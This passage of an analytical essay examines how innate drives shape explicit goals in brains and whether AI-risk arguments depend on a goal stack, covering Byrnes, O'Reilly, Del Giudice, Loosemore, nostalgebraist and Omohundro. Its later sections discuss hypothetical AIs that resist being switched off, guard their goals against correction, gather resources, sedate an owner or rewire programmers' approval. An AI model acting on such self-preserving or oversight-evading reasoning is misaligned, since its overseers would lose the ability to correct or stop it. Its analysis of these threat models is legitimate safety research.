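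An engineer who wants the AI to value trees faces the same problem as the genome if the tree-counting function must be finished before training. If it can wait, the engineer could train the network first, show it pictures of trees and other things, and look for an internal pattern that distinguishes them. The engineer could then connect the AI's evaluations to that pattern and check the connection again after further training. Motivational machinery added this way could refer to learned concepts because the network would already have learned them, and it might even combine them into new goals.

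Searching by example would not be easy. A pattern that responds correctly to the engineer's pictures may respond to something other than trees in unfamiliar situations. The reader who proposed this method expects the problem to get worse as systems become more capable, because they may not use human concepts at all. People treat a coin toss as chance, but a system that could calculate the air currents and the spin would not need to. If a system had no concept that matched "tree", the engineer's search could not find one.

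Turner compares evolution, which had an enormous number of tries, with engineers, who can reason about consequences but can't run large numbers of very advanced AIs and keep only those that turn out well. Turner hopes engineers can copy evolution's indirect methods, since most people come to care about their families even though, on this argument, no gene refers to the concept of a family. But evolution's methods could fail often, as long as enough people raised enough children. Some people care very little about others, and an engineer who wanted an AI to care about people would presumably want a better success rate.

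The argument applies to motivation that is built before learning and never revised. The human genome has to build motivation this way, but an AI's motivation is built this way only if its designers choose to do so or don't know how to do otherwise.

### Influence without authorship

The argument can support the strong conclusion that innate motivation has no influence on what a person's explicit goals are about, or the weaker one that it influences those goals but doesn't write them.

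The strong conclusion doesn't follow from the premises, and it is almost certainly false. Learning can tie innate signals to learned concepts, which makes goals containing those concepts more attractive. *Human values and biases are inaccessible to the genome* doesn't endorse the strong conclusion either. In the comments on the post, its defenders deny arguing for a blank slate and agree that genes can make people more or less inclined to seek power. They ask how genes do this without referring to the concept of power.

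One reader suggests a way to measure how precise the genome's influence is. If a gene's only visible effect were to change how its carriers thought about seeking power, the genome would have fine control over that concept, even if the mechanism were indirect. Showing that the gene had no other effect would be difficult, because a gene that made people bolder in general might also make them seek power.

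The weak conclusion is better supported. For goals like "get out of debt", it is about as secure as anything in this area, because no innate mechanism could have specified in advance that the goal would be about debt. For goals about parents, children or rivals, it is probable but less certain, since imprinting or an inborn model of the world might give the innate machinery enough of a connection to fill in a simple template. The conclusion doesn't apply to learned motivation or to machinery that engineers add after training.

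The weak conclusion also leaves open what puts the goal on the stack. Innate machinery might store a goal that deliberation had composed. It may then affect whether the goal is pursued without determining the goal's content.

If innate motivation had no influence on the content of people's goals, it would be a strange coincidence that so many want children. But if the genome had written the goal "have as many descendants as possible", we would expect men to compete to donate sperm. Alexander says he wants children because he likes them and feels a vague moral obligation, but he has no wish to donate to hundreds of sperm banks. An innate fondness for children, combined with what he has learned about families and duties, could produce his goal without any gene describing it.

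## If motivation does not write goals, how does it steer deliberation?

If no gene describes the goal of having children or of eating noodles, an innate drive has to influence such goals in some other way. It might affect how good each thought seems, so that the attractive ones persist. It might help select a goal and then have much less influence until the person achieves that goal or gives up. Or it might trigger an emotion that gives deliberation a goal, in which case motivation would have a more direct role than the objection implies.

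### Scoring thoughts

Byrnes has worked out the first of these possibilities in the most detail, and he revised his account in 2026. He divides the brain into a part that learns and a part that genes mostly fix. The learning part, which includes the cortex, starts life knowing nothing about the world. The fixed part, which includes the hypothalamus and brainstem, turns inputs into outputs in a fairly simple way, with no understanding of the world and no goals for the future.

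In this model, a decision takes four steps:

1. The cortex produces a thought, which may be a plan, a memory or an idle fancy.
2. Hundreds or thousands of learned predictors each estimate one thing about where the thought will lead, such as a sweet taste, goosebumps or tears. One of them estimates how good the thought is overall.
3. The fixed part combines these estimates with what it detects directly, such as pain, hunger or nausea, and gives the thought a valence.
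4. If the valence is positive, the thought persists, can control movement and leads to further thoughts. If it is clearly negative, the cortex drops the thought and produces another.

Innate machinery can't locate learned concepts, so the predictors turn every thought into the same standard list of estimates. The fixed part then doesn't have to identify which pattern in the cortex means "noodles". Often it uses the overall estimate unchanged, and the valence comes entirely from what the person has learned. It can also override the estimate, as when a salt-deprived rat is about to taste salt.

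Byrnes compares this with the way some bacteria swim. A bacterium moves in a straight line and occasionally turns in a random direction. It turns less often when conditions are improving, so on average it ends up somewhere better, even though it has no representation of a destination. He suggests that a mechanism like this could have evolved into human thinking as the options expanded from directions to thoughts.

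People would then compare many options one at a time, such as going to the gym and then going to the café. Recordings from rats' brains fit this part of the model, because rats at a fork in a maze appear to imagine one route and then the other. The recordings don't show that the hypothalamus and brainstem score the two routes.

### From a taste to a plan

Byrnes's main example is his wish for another slice of prinsesstårta, a Swedish layer cake. Before he first tried it, he would have said it would be good, but his predictors predicted only mild pleasure. When he took a bite, the taste signals added to his knowledge of cakes in the cortex and set off innate reactions in the brainstem, including salivation and a high valence.

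The predictors had estimated too low, so the fixed part sent them a correction. They adjusted their response to whatever thought was active at the time, which was roughly "me eating prinsesstårta". From then on, that thought had a high valence even with no cake in the room.

Machine learning researchers call this step credit assignment, and it can credit the wrong thing. Byrnes retells a story by the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett, who felt butterflies in her stomach on a date and took them for love, then found later that evening that she was coming down with flu.

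Two years after the first slice, Byrnes thinks of the cake again. The table shows how his thoughts might develop, with invented valences.

| Thought | Valence | Is there an explicit goal? |
|---|---|---|
| That prinsesstårta was delicious | 1 | No, only a pleasant memory |
| I want to eat a slice again | 2 | Yes, the thought describes a state to bring about |
| A bakery could make one for my birthday | 3 | Yes, with the outline of a plan |
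| I'll phone the bakery this afternoon | 5 | Yes, with a subgoal |
| This forkful is on its way to my mouth | 9 | Yes, and he has almost achieved it |

The explicit goal appears in the second row. The cortex composed it from concepts it had already learned, and the fixed part only marked it as good. The goal was not pushed onto a stack, and is not held in place by one afterwards. Byrnes says the cake is a goal of his "at least when I'm thinking about it".

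His thoughts move down the table because the predictors learned a general pattern early in his life. Idle thoughts about something often come just before plans to get it, and plans often come just before getting it. A thought closer to the real event therefore has a higher valence. A new thought is more likely to persist if it is a step towards the cake than if it is a step back.

A drive can interfere with the plan without changing its content. Suppose Byrnes feels sick as he is about to phone the bakery. One predictor estimates that the call will lead to eating, the fixed part detects the nausea, and the valence of the call falls. He may still order the cake for next week if the overall estimate is high enough. He may also think of himself as someone who plans ahead, a separate thought with its own valence.

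Byrnes admits he has no rigorous model of the planning step. One reader objected that a vivid daydream about eating the cake activates the idea of eating it far more than the thought of going to a cash machine to get money for eggs and milk, although the trip is more likely to lead to cake. In January 2026, Byrnes revised this part of the account so it no longer depends on how strongly a thought activates the idea. He now says only that some signal in the cortex must distinguish workable plans from fantasies, since people can tell them apart, and that the predictors learn to use it. That is reasonable, but the account then relies mostly on an unidentified signal to explain how a liking for cake becomes a plan with several steps.

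### Means that become ends

A goal stack keeps a subgoal separate from the goal it serves. Byrnes doubts that the brain makes a similarly deep distinction between instrumental preferences, for things that are useful, and final preferences, for things that are good in themselves. In his model, a thought with a high valence persists in the same way whether the preference is instrumental or final.

When he first had a smartphone, for example, he took it out of his pocket to check Twitter. The thought "take out the phone and check Twitter" had a high valence, but only the second half made it attractive. After enough repetitions, credit assignment attached valence to taking out the phone itself, and he found himself doing it with no idea why.

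He also cites a survey in which only some people described the existence of beautiful things as a final goal, even if the things were deep underground where nobody would ever see them. He finds it interesting that some people would have to stop and think before answering. This would be odd if the brain kept a list of final goals that people could consult. But people also have to stop and think to recall things they have certainly stored, such as an old address, so their hesitation is only weak evidence against such a list.

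### Selecting a goal and engaging with it

In Byrnes's model, the same scoring process operates before and after a person decides what to do. O'Reilly, Hazy and colleagues (2014), in *Goal-Driven Cognition in the Brain*, propose instead that the brain weighs costs and benefits carefully while a person is selecting a goal, then values progress towards that goal much more than anything else once the person is engaged with it. Signs of progress trigger the release of dopamine, a chemical signal that reinforces the actions that led to the progress.

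The difference would explain why people agonise over which email to answer first and then play solitaire for a whole flight. It would also explain some procrastination. A person absorbed in writing a paper may hardly notice the effort, but their brain records it more accurately, and that record counts against writing another paper when they next select a goal.

Hunger influences which goal a person selects by making goals about food more active. It doesn't determine the selection alone, because the person's surroundings, existing plans and recent experience also influence it. In this account, a goal links a desired outcome to signs of progress and a plan of action. It is explicit even if the person isn't conscious of it, because the brain uses this representation to choose actions and track their progress.

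O'Reilly and colleagues suggest which brain areas do this work:

- The orbitofrontal cortex, just above the eyes, keeps a running estimate of progress towards the outcome.
- The anterior cingulate cortex, on the inner surface of the frontal lobes, estimates the costs of each way of pursuing a goal and whether it is worth them.
- The dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, higher up and towards the side, holds plans and strategies, which people abandon more readily than goals.
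- The ventral striatum, deep in the brain, learns to expect rewards and may act as a gate that lets a goal into the first two areas and clears it after success.

A gate like this could store a goal that deliberation has composed, without the gate itself containing a description of the goal. Letting a goal in and clearing it afterwards resembles pushing and popping on a stack. O'Reilly and colleagues accept that people can nest and stack goals, but they also think several goals can be engaged at once, with the most immediate usually dominating, so theirs is not a strict stack.

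*Prefrontal modulation of striatal engagement*, a later review, supports the general location. It reports that an area overlapping the orbitofrontal cortex is involved both in comparing the values of goals and in staying committed to one. That area could apply a single standard of value throughout, so the finding doesn't show that the brain uses two. O'Reilly and colleagues built a computer model of their proposal, but they tested the first version only on a simple foraging task. They describe as anecdotal the everyday observations that inspired the proposal, such as the obsession of O'Reilly's children with Lego.

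### Emotions that set goals

In *A general motivational architecture for human and animal personality*, Del Giudice gives motivation a more direct role. Evolved motivational systems deal with matters such as safety, status, mating and disgust, and each pursues a biological goal that the brain need not represent. A separate system pursues instrumental goals. It starts with no goals of its own, but it keeps a list of explicit goals, ranks them, derives subgoals and passes the most pressing ones on for action. Emotions connect the motivational systems to this list.

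Suppose someone touches something disgusting. The disgust system detects it and triggers disgust, which puts the abstract goal "clean myself" on the list. From this, the person derives the goal of washing their hands. The biological purpose of disgust is to avoid germs and toxins, but the person can't discover that by introspection, and Del Giudice thinks the disgust system probably doesn't represent it either.

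Emotions can also remove goals. Relief, for example, can end a person's efforts to protect themselves. This is a stronger influence than drives have in CLARION, where their strengths are only an input to a separate mechanism that sets the goal.

Del Giudice counts hunger as an emotion, so on his account hunger could supply the hungry person's first goal, something like "get some food", and deliberation would add the noodles, the restaurant and the bus. This is close to the picture in which motivation writes the bottom goal. However, Del Giudice assumes a loose hierarchy, not a stack, and the person may rank a goal that comes from an emotion below other goals and never act on it.

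These goals are so abstract that they may avoid the problem of learned concepts. Evolution could perhaps have built in "clean myself" without building in a concept of soap. But something still has to connect that goal to what the person has learned about soap, and Del Giudice doesn't specify how this happens. If disgust only makes thoughts of washing attractive, and the rest is learned, then his account is hard to tell apart from Byrnes's.

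The neuroscientist Edmund Rolls describes the role of emotion differently in *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related* (2025). He says a motivational state is one in which an animal acts to obtain a reward or avoid a punisher, and an emotion is a state that occurs when the reward or punisher arrives or fails to arrive. The disgust would then be a response to touching the object, and the attempt to get clean would belong to motivation. The disagreement is partly about words, but also about whether a feeling like disgust contains any information about what to do next.

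### Does "motivation" explain anything?

Saying that a "status system" makes people seek status seems only to rename the behaviour it should explain. Murayama and Jach (2025), in *A critique of motivation constructs to explain higher-order behavior*, call this the black-box problem. Their main example is the need for competence, which psychologists have used to explain why monkeys solve puzzles for no reward and why people study a subject for years. The need helps predict such behaviour but doesn't explain what mechanism inside the person produces it.

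Murayama and Jach show how one might explain motivated behaviour through the processes that produce it. Suppose an agent notices a gap in its knowledge, estimates how rewarding the missing information would be, and looks for it if the value is high enough. Finding the information is rewarding, so the agent values similar information more in future. It also knows more, and so notices further gaps. Such an agent will keep learning as if it needed to feel competent, although its designer did not include that need. Murayama and Jach cite O'Reilly's 2020 model as another that produces motivated behaviour without a component called motivation.

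The example assumes that the agent already finds information rewarding, so that still has to be explained. Nathalie André and Roy Baumeister make this point in a commentary published with Murayama and Jach's article. They note that people know they don't know the phone numbers of distant strangers, but have no wish to learn them. Murayama and Jach accept that they can't eliminate every assumption of this kind. They want researchers to keep broad motives and add a lower-level account of the processes that produce the behaviour.

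In *It's bigger on the inside* (2025), Del Giudice agrees with the criticism but replies that researchers have been looking inside the black box for decades, starting from studies of animal behaviour and John Bowlby's work on children's attachment to their carers. The motivational systems these researchers describe are mechanisms that respond to particular cues, and several groups have simulated the attachment system on a computer.

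The reply is convincing for attachment, where distance from the carer turns the system on and closeness turns it off. It is less convincing for the step from an emotion to a goal, because Del Giudice describes the system that manages explicit goals as a stand-in for many processes he doesn't specify.

Byrnes's model leaves a different part unexplained. The innate response to a sweet taste is fairly well understood, but he says nobody knows which innate circuits lie behind his occasional wish to do a silly dance in front of a mirror. For desires like that, saying that the fixed part gave the thought a high valence explains little more than saying that he felt motivated.

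### Evidence that could separate the accounts

All three accounts combine accepted findings with a good deal of conjecture. Byrnes says he is describing his own beliefs rather than a consensus among neuroscientists. Del Giudice describes his architecture as an abstract framework with speculative assumptions, not a model of the brain.

| Account | Better supported | Mostly conjecture |
|---|---|---|
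| Byrnes | Taste signals reach both the cortex and the brainstem, and rats consider routes in sequence | How the steps of a plan gain valence, and which innate circuits produce social desires |
| O'Reilly and colleagues | The brain areas they name take part in choosing and keeping goals | A different standard of value once a goal is engaged |
| Del Giudice | Some motivational systems suppress others, as when a frightened child stops playing | Emotions that supply goals with a content of their own |

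The idea that the cortex learns from scratch is also disputed. In *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”*, Byrnes counts O'Reilly among its supporters and expects evolutionary psychologists such as Leda Cosmides and John Tooby to reject it. Del Giudice's view of emotions builds on theirs. If the cortex contains some innate concepts, it is easier to see how disgust could produce the goal of getting clean.

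Byrnes argues that every desire traces back to the fixed part, pointing out that if programmers gave the game-playing program MuZero a reward of zero for everything, it would produce random outputs forever and never start fighting for justice. This shows that a learning program of that type needs a reward, but not that a human cortex has no innate goals.

Comparing how people value their options just before and just after they choose would help to test O'Reilly's account. If the alternatives lose much of their value as soon as someone chooses, before any progress, that would favour two separate states. If they lose value only as the goal gets closer, a single scoring process would be enough to explain it. The experiments on persistence give some support to each view, because commitment starts before people have invested anything, but their attention to alternatives keeps falling as they make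 progress.

Del Giudice's account is harder to test against Byrnes's. If disgust supplies the goal of getting clean, that goal should be present before the person thinks of any way to achieve it, and should guide the search for one. If disgust only affects valence, the goal should appear only once the cortex happens to produce it. Adults have had years to learn that washing helps, so the thought will come to them at once in either case. The best subjects would be young animals that had never got clean after feeling disgust, provided researchers could recognise such a goal in their brain activity.

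### Can a goal drift away from its drive?

Even a goal that serves a drive well serves it only indirectly. *Active Inference, homeostatic regulation and adaptive behavioural control* points out that going to a restaurant doesn't in itself raise anyone's blood sugar. The three accounts differ on how far a goal can be separated from the drive.

Suppose someone first went to the noodle restaurant because they were hungry, and they have gone there every Friday for years. Then the cook leaves and the noodles become terrible.

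In Byrnes's model, the years of good meals have given the restaurant a valence of its own, so the person may want to go there without being hungry, much as he reached for his phone without a reason. A bad bowl of noodles starts to correct this, because the brainstem responds directly to taste. The correction will be weaker if they now value the walk there or being a regular customer. Goals should therefore drift furthest when the fixed part can't detect their results directly.

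O'Reilly and colleagues would expect the person, once engaged with tonight's trip, to complete it even if a neighbour warns them about the new cook. The bad meal then counts against the restaurant next Friday. This kind of drift should be brief, because they think an engaged goal lasts for hours or perhaps a few days. They also allow a slower kind, in which culture shapes what people find rewarding, so that someone may want to write a paper about goals. They maintain that even this goal must ultimately depend on some innate reward.

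In Del Giudice's architecture, hunger keeps supplying the same abstract goal, and going to a restaurant is only a means that deliberation can replace. Learning what hunger is for doesn't change how hunger works. A person may decide to regulate their calories, but their hunger will still respond to blood sugar and flavour. Goals derived from a motivational system are less constrained, and one such as "become a surgeon" can last for decades while the emotions that led to it come and go.

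The accounts differ on why the person might still set out every Friday despite the noodles. Byrnes would say the restaurant may have become attractive in its own right. O'Reilly and colleagues would say something must still make the trip worth selecting each week. Del Giudice would look for another motivational system that the trip now serves, such as affiliation, if the friend still works in the kitchen.

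## Do arguments about AI risk depend on a goal stack?

People's goals can fade, drift away from the needs that produced them, or lose out to something more attractive. Some of the best-known arguments that advanced AI would be dangerous instead describe an agent that pursues one goal whatever anyone tells it. Richard Loosemore, a cognitive scientist who designs AI systems, argues that only a machine with something like a goal stack would behave this way, and that such a machine could never become intelligent enough to be a threat.

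### Three disasters and the design behind them

In *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip*, Loosemore (2014) examines three disasters that other writers have predicted from artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can learn and act about as broadly as people can. In one, people program an AI to maximise human pleasure and it puts everybody on an intravenous dopamine drip. In another, from Yudkowsky, an AI that has learned to treat smiling faces as a sign of happiness fills the galaxy with tiny smiley faces. In the third, the AI researcher Steve Omohundro predicts that, without special precautions, an AI will resist being turned off, copy itself onto other machines and take resources without regard for anyone's safety.

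Loosemore thinks the dopamine drip and smiley-face scenarios are contradictory, because the AI in them is too clever for anyone to stop, yet can't see that it has misunderstood what its makers wanted.

Loosemore traces all three disasters to a design he calls Canonical Logical AI. Its knowledge consists of symbols with clear meanings, which it combines into statements that can be more or less true. Its goals are statements of the same kind, and it breaks each goal down into subgoals. A utility function scores every possible state of the world by how much the AI prefers it, and the AI does whatever it expects to score highest. He describes the goal machinery as an extension of means-ends analysis, which makes it a descendant of GPS.

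In online discussion of the paper, he called this arrangement a goal stack based on a utility function and said that people who build AI consider it unworkable. His evidence was that every AI builder he had talked to agreed, including those at the symposium where he presented the paper. That sample is small and probably sympathetic. Programs like STRIPS show that goal stacks can work on narrow problems, so his claim has to be about machines with general intelligence, which nobody at the symposium had built.

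The disasters also require what Loosemore calls the "Doctrine of Logical Infallibility", under which the AI treats the matter as settled once it concludes that the drip is the best plan. But a superintelligent AI would know that its abstract concepts have blurred edges, that its probabilities can be wrong, and that it often has to cut a search short and might have reached a different answer with more time. If its makers tell it that the drip plan is the result of a design error, the disaster follows only if it goes ahead anyway. Loosemore thinks no coherent system could know that it was fallible and act as if it were not. *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation*, Loosemore's longer version, adds that an AI that ignored such strong evidence would presumably have done so throughout its development, which makes it hard to see how it became so intelligent.

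One safeguard is to make the AI check its plans with its programmers. Yudkowsky worried that an AI with the goal of satisfying its programmers might rewire their brains so that they approved. Loosemore asks why it would not have to check with them before doing that. Yudkowsky seems to treat approval as a goal, which rewiring the programmers would achieve. Loosemore seems to treat it as a precondition of every action, as being at the tram stop is a precondition of boarding the tram, so the AI would need the programmers' approval before rewiring them.

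### Many weak constraints instead of one goal

Loosemore's alternative is a "swarm relaxation" system, in which weak constraints connect a large number of units, many of which don't stand for anything in particular. The system can violate a constraint, but there is a penalty for doing so. All the units adjust to one another at once until they settle into a state that satisfies most of the constraints reasonably well. Plans form in the same way. A few general ideas become active and bring up more and more detailed ones, and everything else the system knows can influence the details. Motivation would work like this too, so no single statement would determine what the system wanted.

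Suppose the owner of a household robot wants to be relaxed when guests arrive at eight. The robot could spend the afternoon tidying the flat, or it could put a sedative in the owner's tea. The table compares the two plans using invented numbers. Each plan gets a rating from −1 to 1 for how well it satisfies each constraint, and the robot multiplies that rating by the constraint's weight.

| Constraint | Weight | Tidy the flat | Sedate the owner |
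|---|---|---|---|
| The owner is relaxed at eight | 5 | 0.6 × 5 = 3 | 1 × 5 = 5 |
| The owner would agree to the plan | 3 | 1 × 3 = 3 | −1 × 3 = −3 |
| The owner can talk to the guests | 3 | 1 × 3 = 3 | −1 × 3 = −3 |
| The plan takes little effort | 1 | −0.5 × 1 = −0.5 | 1 × 1 = 1 |
| Total | | 8.5 | 0 |

A robot whose only goal was to relax its owner would choose the sedative. With all four constraints, it tidies the flat, and it would still do so if its designers had forgotten any one of them. If they had forgotten both the owner's agreement and the conversation with the guests, the robot would choose the sedative, by 6 to 2.5.

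The example shows why Loosemore expects swarm relaxation systems to be hard to break, although a real one wouldn't add up a list like this. *Safety of human-like motivation systems* makes a similar claim about physical damage. Loosemore thinks a cosmic ray that hit the part of an AGI that handles motivation would be about as likely to produce new, violent motives as to give a person a working third arm. This is convincing for random damage, but less so for mistakes in training or design, which could distort many constraints in the same direction.

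One critic objected that anyone can add up a system's urges and constraints, as the table does, and call the total a utility function. That is true, but it doesn't show that the system would behave like the AI in the disaster scenarios. How hard the system searches for plans may matter more than whether its motivation can be written as one formula. A robot that settles on the first reasonable plan may never consider using sedatives, while one that searches every possible plan for the highest total is much more likely to find a terrible plan that satisfies every constraint its designers remembered.

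Loosemore counts no human-level machines of the logical kind and about seven billion human-level swarm relaxation systems, all of them people. He concedes that nobody has built a complete artificial one. The human example is good evidence that general intelligence doesn't require a goal stack, but weaker evidence that swarm relaxation systems are safe, since people have started many wars. Loosemore would leave the parts of human motivation he considers most to blame, mainly selfishness and aggression, out of an artificial system.

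### A motivation system underneath the goals

Loosemore had already separated motivation from goals in a 2005 message to SL4, a mailing list about advanced AI. He proposed an AI with a motivational and emotional system "distinct from the immediate goal stack". Such an AI could use a stack to plan, but its motivation would not come from the statement at the bottom of the stack.

Loosemore argued against relying on the stack alone because important goals are vague. A program can work with "put the red pyramid on the green block". If the bottom goal is "improve yourself", the program has to decide what that means before it can derive any subgoals, and Loosemore thought no one could predict what it would then do. In a motivation system, self-improvement could be one tendency among many, as it is in most people. An opponent replied that the goal was indeterminate only because Loosemore had given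 it no criteria for success. That is a fair answer for self-improvement, which could be defined as a greater ability to achieve other goals, but criteria for "be a good friend" would be much harder to write.

Michael Wilson (2005), in *Re: Loosemore's Proposal*, complained that almost nobody on the list held the view Loosemore was attacking, and that researchers had been trying designs like his for two decades. Loosemore wanted to put small systems with different motivations into simple virtual worlds to see which were stable and cooperative. Wilson found the experiments reasonable in themselves but thought that designing a friendly motivation system by trial and error would probably get everyone killed.

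Loosemore (2005) also thought that an AI could overrule its motives by understanding them. In *On the dangers of AI (Phase 2)*, he gives the example of shouting at his son under stress, regretting it afterwards, and wishing he could switch off his anger permanently. He says this wish comes from pure self-knowledge and not from another motive. That seems doubtful, because a father who didn't care about his son could know just as much about his temper and have no wish to change it.

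The same difficulty affects Loosemore's prediction about an AI whose only motive is curiosity and which can choose what to enjoy. He expects it to choose compassion, because most other choices risk wiping out all thinking beings. But an AI with no preference either way would have no reason to mind that risk. Loosemore claims only that the AI would be slightly inclined towards compassion.

### Understanding without caring

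The usual reply to Loosemore about the drip is likewise that an AI can understand exactly what its makers meant and still not be moved by it. *Is the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility Taken Seriously?*, a response to his essay, explains that Yudkowsky's version of the disaster doesn't require the AI to think it is infallible. The AI understands the protests and learns that its makers now regard the goal they gave it as a mistake. It carries on because nobody programmed it to want what its makers want.

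A comment under Loosemore's longer essay describes programmers who code a rule called B001 to define benevolence and build an AI that maximises it. Later, the AI works out that they would have preferred a different rule, B002. Switching to B002 would produce less of what B001 measures, so an AI that chooses its actions by B001 has no reason to switch.

This answers Loosemore's charge of contradiction. He treats the drip plan as a conclusion that evidence should overturn, but the protests are evidence about what the makers want, and the AI isn't wrong about that. The AI also doesn't ignore any evidence, so nothing would have stopped it from becoming intelligent. Loosemore predicts that it would redesign itself as a swarm relaxation system, but it has no need to if there is no contradiction for it to discover.

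People can likewise learn that they evolved to like sweet food, and eat cookies anyway. So a mind doesn't need a goal stack to understand where its motives came from and still keep them.

Engineers could instead tell the AI to adopt better values as soon as it is intelligent enough to understand them. But they would have to write this instruction in a form that the AI can follow while it is still much less intelligent. If they describe "better values" badly, the AI will change itself to fit that description, and by the time it can recognize the error, it won't be motivated to correct it. As with the AI that was meant to value trees, engineers can avoid this if they can still change the AI's motivation after it has learned the relevant concepts.

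The reply doesn't show that anyone would build an AI whose goal was isolated from its knowledge in this way. In the design that Loosemore criticises, goals and beliefs are statements in the same form. If the AI interprets "happy" in its goal using everything it knows about happiness, understanding happiness better will change what it aims for. To keep B001 fixed, the designers would have to separate it from that knowledge. One defender of Loosemore compares this to designing a car whose wheels fall off when the driver presses a button, which is possible but takes extra work for no benefit.

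However, connecting the goal to the AI's knowledge would not be enough. An AI that understood "happy" perfectly might correctly conclude that people on the drip were happy. Its makers' mistake would then be that they asked only for happiness, and the AI could discover this without becoming any more inclined to correct the mistake.

### Why expect one fixed goal?

The blogger nostalgebraist (2022), in *why assume AGIs will optimize for fixed goals?*, attacks a broader assumption than the goal stack. Writers on AI safety often imagine an AI whose many abilities sit inside a wrapper, an outermost process that pursues one final goal and decides when to use each ability. When such an AI plays chess, its skill comes from the part that tries to win, and the wrapper only decides that playing chess serves the final goal. Nothing the AI learns inside the wrapper can change that goal.

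The wrapper need not be a stack, and its goal can be as complicated as one likes, but the goal must be fixed. Nostalgebraist observes that people became far more capable than other apes without this structure. They reason from ends to means in many parts of their lives, but no permanent goal directs all of that reasoning, and they often welcome changes in what they want. Some people come to care about animals and give up meat. Others have children partly because they expect parenthood to change their values.

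If an AI could be like this, it might be unsure about morality and open to persuasion. Nostalgebraist thinks people might still lose their place as the dominant species, which would be bad, but less bad than the "inevitable world-ending nightmare" that seems to follow from a fixed goal.

People do have fixed needs for food, warmth and safety, and nobody is easily talked out of eating, but these needs are better examples of stable drives than of stable goals. Hunger lasts a lifetime while the goals it leads to come and go, and people can resist it, as hunger strikers do. A person therefore has constant pressures but no constant goal for the wrapper to pursue.

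### How unstable goals might settle

According to the main reply to nostalgebraist, an AI's goals may start out unstable but will tend to become stable, because pursuing a stable goal is more effective. In one example, Alice turns into a werewolf at every full moon. The human Alice and the werewolf want different things, and each undoes the other's work. Once she can, the human Alice will lock the werewolf up or find a cure. Or the two might agree to become a single agent that pursues a compromise, since both would get more of what they want. Alice doesn't need a stable goal to begin with, because at any moment she would prefer that her current goal be the permanent one.

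The research group AI Impacts (2021) likewise thinks agents with preferences are probably under pressure to become more coherent and so more goal-directed.

The argument works for Alice because both of her selves care about the rest of the month, but many goals don't reach that far ahead. Someone who wants noodles tonight has no reason to stop their future self from wanting eggs tomorrow. If most of an AI's goals were about the next few hours, it could change them constantly without trying to make any of them permanent. An agent has reason to keep its goals stable when at least one of them concerns the distant future and the agent can see that its later self might abandon that goal.

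A later review of nostalgebraist's post gives another reason for scepticism. It argues that if effectiveness pulled every capable mind towards a fixed goal, it should also have made people automatically strategic, and Salamon's examples suggest that it hasn't. The reviewer also distrusts arguments that predict the same structure for all AI systems, because what a system learns depends enormously on its training data. Even *In Defense of Wrapper-Minds* doesn't claim that every intelligent agent tends to become a wrapper-mind.

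People are only limited evidence here, because they can't edit their own motivation. The human Alice would find a cure much sooner if she could rewrite the werewolf's source code. An AI with that ability might settle its internal conflicts far more thoroughly than any person has, but only if it has conflicts it thinks are worth settling.

### Worry without a goal slot

One researcher has explicitly rejected the view, held by some people, that warnings about AI assume it will have a neat goal slot into which its makers might put the wrong thing. He thinks most of the alignment problem is aiming a powerful mind at anything at all, and he expects the first such minds to be a mess of interconnected parts with no separate goal. In his view, what they end up doing will depend on how they resolve their internal tensions. He thinks building an AI with anything like a stable goal slot would be an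 achievement, and he doubts that developers will manage it without deliberate effort.

He does expect a superintelligent AI to eventually become organised around a particular goal, at least in its behaviour. By then it would not let anyone change the goal. On this view, the lack of a goal slot makes the problem worse, because the makers have no explicit goal to correct while they still can.

Suppose an AI likes to produce water, then learns that some water contains ordinary hydrogen and some contains the heavier form, deuterium. One part of the AI might favour ordinary water and another part heavy water, so that it kept converting each into the other. This wastes resources, so a capable AI has a reason to stop. It might decide on reflection that it had only ever wanted heavy water, or it might settle on nine parts heavy water to one part ordinary, but nobody could have worked out the result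 from its original liking for water. The AI might also remain unsure what its goal refers to and avoid doing anything it couldn't undo. In that case, reflection would make it more cautious without giving it a definite goal.

Pei Wang, in *Motivation Management in AGI Systems*, reaches a similar conclusion about AIs that do start with explicit goals. A general-purpose system always works with too little knowledge and too few resources, so the goals behind its actions can come to conflict with the ones its makers gave it, and its actions can have results that nobody expected. Wang uses this to criticise plans for making AI safe by keeping its goals stable. It counts equally against the hope that flexible goals are harmless, since after enough revisions an AI might pursue nothing its makers valued.

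### What each argument requires

Loosemore's criticism affects some arguments about AI risk much more than others.

| Argument | What the AI must have |
|---|---|
| It carries out a badly worded command to the letter | A goal statement that it plans from and never reinterprets, like the bottom goal on a stack |
| Its makers could make it safe by replacing its goal | A goal slot, or at least a goal they can find and change |
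| It protects its final goal from change | An explicit final goal, which it can use to judge what a change would lead to |
| It understands what its makers want and isn't moved | Motivation that doesn't follow from knowing what they want |
| It gathers resources and avoids being switched off | Persistent steering towards outcomes that these things help with, and enough foresight to see that they help |

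The dopamine drip can illustrate two of these arguments. Loosemore's objection to rigid goal statements applies if the AI goes wrong because it interprets the word "pleasure" too literally. But the AI needs no goal statement at all if it goes wrong because a scoring rule determines what it pursues. The smiley faces are an example of this second kind of failure, because Yudkowsky's AI has a neural network that classifies pictures, and a classifier isn't a sentence that the AI reads and reasons from. Loosemore was therefore wrong to treat the two disasters as products of the same design.

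The argument that an AI would protect its goal depends on an explicit final goal but not on a stack. In the usual illustration, Gandhi refuses a pill that would make him want to kill people, because he judges its effects by his current values. An agent that only tends towards an outcome can't judge changes this way. It might still resist them out of habit, but that would be a result of its training rather than of having a goal.

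In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) holds that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. This claim doesn't require a goal stack. If people can understand evolution without adopting its results as their aims, then a mind whose final goals are hard to state can similarly understand how it was shaped without adopting the results as its aims.

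In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2008) claims that the tendencies he describes will appear in sufficiently advanced AI "of any design" unless something explicitly counteracts them. He calls them drives, but they are closer to subgoals than to hunger, because most of them help to achieve almost any goal. Loosemore replies that only an AI that put efficiency above everything else would pursue them so fanatically, and he is probably right. But a moderate version of Omohundro's claim still holds, because even an agent whose goals keep changing will usually do better at each of them if it has money and has not been switched off.

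The claim about any design is still too broad. The beacon-following robot steers persistently, but it would not hide from someone about to switch it off, because it can't predict that being off would keep it from the charger. A household robot that plans its trips across town might predict this, whether or not it keeps its goals on a stack.

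## Do today's AI systems hold explicit goals?

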